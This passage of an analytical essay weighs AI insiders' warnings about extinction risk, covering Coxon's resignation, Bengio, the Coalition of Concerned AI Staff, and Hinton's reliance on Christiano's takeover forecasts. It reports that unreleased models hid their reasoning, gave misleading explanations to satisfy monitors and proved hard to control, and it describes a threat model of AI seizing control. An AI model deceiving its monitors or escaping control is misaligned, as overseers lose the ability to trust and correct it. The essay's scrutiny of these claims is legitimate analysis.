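Colleagues soon backed him up. "It's what we've all been saying", one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Other staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected public statements from nine people, including Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious. He said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

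Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to say what people at the two companies believe, but not what AI will do to the world. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields an extinction would involve.

Coxon's posts also qualify his claim about what AI developers believe. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reported. Nine public statements can't show what thousands of employees think, and people who worry about AI may choose to work at Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. An anonymous survey at each company would show how common the fear is. Hubinger qualified his estimate too, adding that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about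 a superintelligence that AI systems might help to build.

Staff have a stronger claim to be heard about what unreleased models can do. When Bengio responded to Coxon's resignation, he said that scientists often notice risks months before a company releases a model, according to a CNBC report that the Chinese site Wallstreetcn relayed. That November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people about unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports them saying that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had sometimes found it impossible to keep the systems under control.

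Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, told NPR that the public relies on developers to investigate incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that developers were doing neither. California requires companies to report "critical" incidents, but the threshold is so high that OpenAI's break-ins don't meet it. Anyone with time can read Bostrom or learn to train a small network, but companies decide who sees their unreleased models. Access is therefore now the hardest of the four lines to cross.

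This creates a difficulty for Bengio's open letter, in which he urged staff who truly put safety first to leave. He accepted that they know far more than the public, and that this is a real reason to stay. Resigning lets a researcher speak more freely, but her knowledge then goes out of date with each new model. If she stays, she can see the new models but risks her job by describing them. Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, had announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She encouraged people to ask whether they should leave and, if they stayed, how to use their leverage. Whether employees leave or stay, the public would still depend on them choosing to disclose facts that a regulator could demand.

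### Hinton and Christiano

Hinton now relies on someone else for the most alarming part of his message. "I'm the one who's sort of been scaring other people", he said on 11 November 2026. He had been telling them AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, but had then gone to lectures by Paul Christiano, who thought it might happen within 18 months. "And that's terrifying", Hinton said, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026). He planned to tell the leaders of the EU's 27 countries this two days later in Dublin, at their first AI summit.

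Christiano specialises in the alignment problem. At OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots polite and useful enough to release. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee that decides whether OpenAI can release new models. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, he combines a research record, long study of the problem and some access to OpenAI without being its employee.

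He has also worked with people on both sides of the old line. He published a paper on logic with Yudkowsky in 2013 and an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). When Hinton defers to him, a founder of deep learning is learning about its dangers from a former collaborator of its best-known outside critic.

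Christiano's own forecast is more qualified than Hinton's summary of it. In the Toronto lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military. He put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, but he hoped they wouldn't, and he said that any number was a subjective opinion.

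The 18 months come from the near end of Christiano's range. In October he told reporters there was "a real chance" that within six to 18 months AI systems would be so capable that people would struggle to win a fight against them, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He was describing what AI could do if it turned on people, not predicting that it would. He also said in Toronto that much of the risk lay further off. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which took the figures from Gizmodo.

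He was growing more concerned because AI was improving quickly. In one test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, the share that AI systems did acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He also thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade, and he expected that research on AI itself could speed up in the same way. By November he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two in three, up from even odds two months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data.

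Companies held the best data, which was part of the problem. Christiano said three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic looking at private information and had reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish their results. Without those results, outsiders can't tell how strongly they support his conclusion.

Hinton has good reason to listen to Christiano, who has studied the problem for much longer. Hinton's standing helps the warning reach people who would never attend a lecture on alignment, but it adds little evidence that the forecast is right. A prime minister who had read about the Toronto lectures and then heard Hinton give the 18-month figure in Dublin would have come across the same man's estimate twice.
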